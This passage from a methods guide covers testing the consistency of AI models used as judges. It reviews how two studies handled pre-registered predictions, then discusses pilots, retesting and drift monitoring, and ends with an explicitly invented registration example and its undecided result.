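Setting the 0.90 requirement after a discarded pilot is reasonable, but the requirement affects the results, because repeat agreement is part of the measure being filtered. The researchers therefore also report the results without it, as anyone who has to add a rule late should. Dropping the requirement lowers the mean loss from 0.181 to 0.158 on coherence and raises it from 0.034 to 0.039 on relevance.

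Norman and colleagues recorded their predictions internally on 14 April 2026 and do not claim formal pre-registration. The predictions can count as genuine forecasts only for the models tested afterward. Several also left room for interpretation:

- They predicted that MT-Bench kappas would span at most 5 percentage points across all judges. The span was 13.5 points. They call this "partially confirmed" because the top ten judges spanned 6.5 points, which is also more than 5.
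- They call the prediction about the three reasoning models partially confirmed too, although only one of them kept its position bias below the threshold.
- They predicted that flip rates would rise by a factor of at least 1.5 from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, but did not say for how many judges. They report seven of 16 and count the prediction as confirmed for those seven. Their table of individual results covers 17 judges, and ten of them reach the factor.

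The first two predictions failed to meet their written thresholds. The third can't be assessed because nobody had fixed what would count as success. Readers can check this because Norman and colleagues publish the thresholds beside the outcomes. However, they report single values without confidence intervals, so a judge that scores just above a cut-off may not truly exceed it.

Sunkavalli's protocol supports the strongest claims. All 110,571 recorded calls are timestamped after the protocol was frozen, and an appendix lists every deviation that affected an analysis. The amendment came after independent reviews of the design and before any statistics were computed on the main data. The paper lists the three registered hypotheses that failed alongside those that succeeded.

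Even this protocol didn't specify on how many of the four English essay sets judges should match the accuracy of trained raters. The best judge did so on one. Sunkavalli discloses the gap and adopts the stricter reading, under which the hypothesis fails. Another hypothesis was that judges show more halo than humans, where halo is the tendency to let an overall impression influence every separate criterion. The registered comparison narrowly favored this hypothesis, but a later check on the same essays reversed the result. Sunkavalli admits that a clear failure might not have prompted that check. If researchers examine only welcome or only surprising results more closely, the published results become skewed even when each check is sound.

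Sunkavalli kept the frozen protocol in a system he controlled and uploaded it to a public registry only after collecting the data. The uploaded file matches the frozen one exactly, but that doesn't prove when he froze it. A team can avoid this doubt at no cost by depositing its registration with an outside service before the first call of the main study.

### Using a pilot without spoiling the test

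A pilot, a small trial run before the main test, can reveal a broken parser, an active cache, an error in matching letters to answers or a misconfigured temperature. With only one call per item, it can also show how evenly the judge uses its labels, which the tester needs to know to set the sample size.

After the pilot, the team can still change the instruction, the parser or the number of items, but to keep the test sound it must freeze them before the first call of the main test. The main test uses none of the pilot items, because the team may have adjusted the instruction until the judge handled those items well. The floor does not change after the pilot, because it depends on how the judge will be used, and the pilot contains no information about that.

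A pilot's estimate of self-agreement is too imprecise to use directly for planning. If five of 50 balanced verdicts change, pi is 0.80, but the 95% interval for the flip rate runs from about 3% to 22%, which corresponds to a pi between 0.93 and 0.56. If a team plans for 0.80, the main test may be inconclusive. The team should either plan for a lower value or decide at what true pi it would regret rejecting a judge, then choose enough items to give a judge with that pi a good chance of passing.

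Stopping the main test early because the results look good raises the chance of a false pass, just as repeating the test until it succeeds does. A team that wants to look at the results halfway has to plan for this. For example, it can use a 97.5% bound at each of the two looks, which keeps the total chance of a false pass at or below 5%.

### When to test again

A pass applies only to the judge named in the registration. After any change to the model version, instruction, settings, parser or service, the judge has to meet the same floor in a new full-sized test. The team can reuse the items if nobody has used them to tune the new version, but it can't add the old verdicts to the new sample.

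A judge's results also depend on the material, so a team should test again before using it on another language, another kind of text or a sample with a very different share of fails. Sunkavalli had AI judges score the same Portuguese essays once by separate criteria and once with a single overall score. This change shifted a judge's strictness relative to human scores by anywhere from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations.

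To catch unannounced changes by the provider, Sunkavalli's protocol had every judge score 12 fixed essays at temperature 0 at the start, at the day boundary and at the end of collection. If the scores shifted, he had to stop and void the data. The provider cut off Claude Sonnet 4 during the study, when it had completed only one set of checks, less than three minutes before its last Portuguese essay, so there was no check of its behavior at the start. A check should therefore run both before the first main call and after the last one.

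A team can monitor a judge in regular use by sending it the same 100 items every week and counting verdicts that differ from the stored ones. Suppose 4% of verdicts normally change on a repeated call. An alarm set at ten or more changes would go off by chance in about 0.7% of weeks, which gives a roughly 30% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If an update changes 14% of verdicts, the alarm has about a 90% chance of catching it in the first week. An alarm should lead to a full retest. So should a new version announced by the provider, even if there is no alarm, because 100 items can easily miss a smaller change.

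Teams should also test a successor while the old judge is still available, so that they can keep using it if the successor fails.

### A completed registration and its result

The following registration is invented. A news organization wants a judge to decide which draft summaries an editor checks first.

| Entry | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Date | 1 September 2026, deposited with an outside registry before the first main call |
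| Judge | Model version of 12 May 2026, called directly through the provider's API; temperature 0, reasoning off, cache off, output limit 1,024 tokens; instruction and parser attached |
| Verdict | "Pass" if the article supports every claim in the summary, otherwise "fail" |
| Items | 400 summaries drawn at random from August 2026, one per article, none from the pilot; about half should pass |
| Calls | Five per item in random order: baseline, re-roll, "fail" listed before "pass", second wording, re-roll of the second wording |
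| Coefficient | Scott's pi with frequencies pooled over the two calls |
| Floor | 0.70; with balanced verdicts, this allows 15% to change, the most the editors will accept |
| Bounds | 5th and 95th percentiles of 10,000 resamples of items; fixed random seed; undefined resamples count as below the floor |
| No flips | Lower bound is 1 − (3/400) / chance disagreement |
| Conditions | Baseline against re-roll, label swap and second wording; all three must pass |
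| Missing verdicts | Changed when checking for a pass, unchanged when checking for a fail; retries only after a network error |
| Pass | All three lower bounds above 0.70; the judge goes on to a comparison with the editors' own verdicts |
| Fail | Any upper bound below 0.70; the team rejects the judge |
| Undecided | Anything else; the team doesn't use the judge, and any further test needs a new registration and new items |
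| Retest | After any change to the judge or the kind of summary, or ten or more changed verdicts in the weekly check of 100 items |

The team chose 400 items rather than 348 to allow for errors in the approximation. With 400 items, a judge with a true pi of 0.80 in all three conditions has about an 83% chance of passing if the tests are independent.

All 2,000 replies are readable, and the judge passes 206 of the 400 summaries in the baseline call. These are the results:

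| Baseline compared with | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Agreement | Pi | Lower bound | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-roll | 8 | 6 | 96.5% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 | Clears the floor |
| Label swap | 17 | 21 | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.86 | Clears the floor |
| Second wording | 44 | 10 | 86.5% | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 | Undecided |

The result is undecided because, under the second wording, the data are compatible with a pi as low as 0.67. All three estimates are above 0.70, so a team without a registered rule would probably have announced a pass. The judge changed 54 of its 400 verdicts under the second wording. With this balance of labels, it would have passed with about 48 changes or fewer and failed with about 73 or more.

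The fifth call repeated the second wording and changed 15 verdicts. Repeating the first wording changed 14, so re-rolling accounts for only about a quarter of the 54 changes. Most of the rest go from pass to fail, and the pass rate drops from 51.5% to 43%, so the second wording is apparently stricter. The team can't discard it now as a bad paraphrase, because it approved both wordings before the test.

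Collecting more items would be a poor use of effort, because if the true pi is 0.73, the team would need more than 3,000 new summaries for an 80% chance of clearing 0.70 in this condition alone. The team would do better to find out which summaries' verdicts changed, state in the instruction whether a trivial slip counts as an unsupported claim, and register a test of the revised judge on new items.
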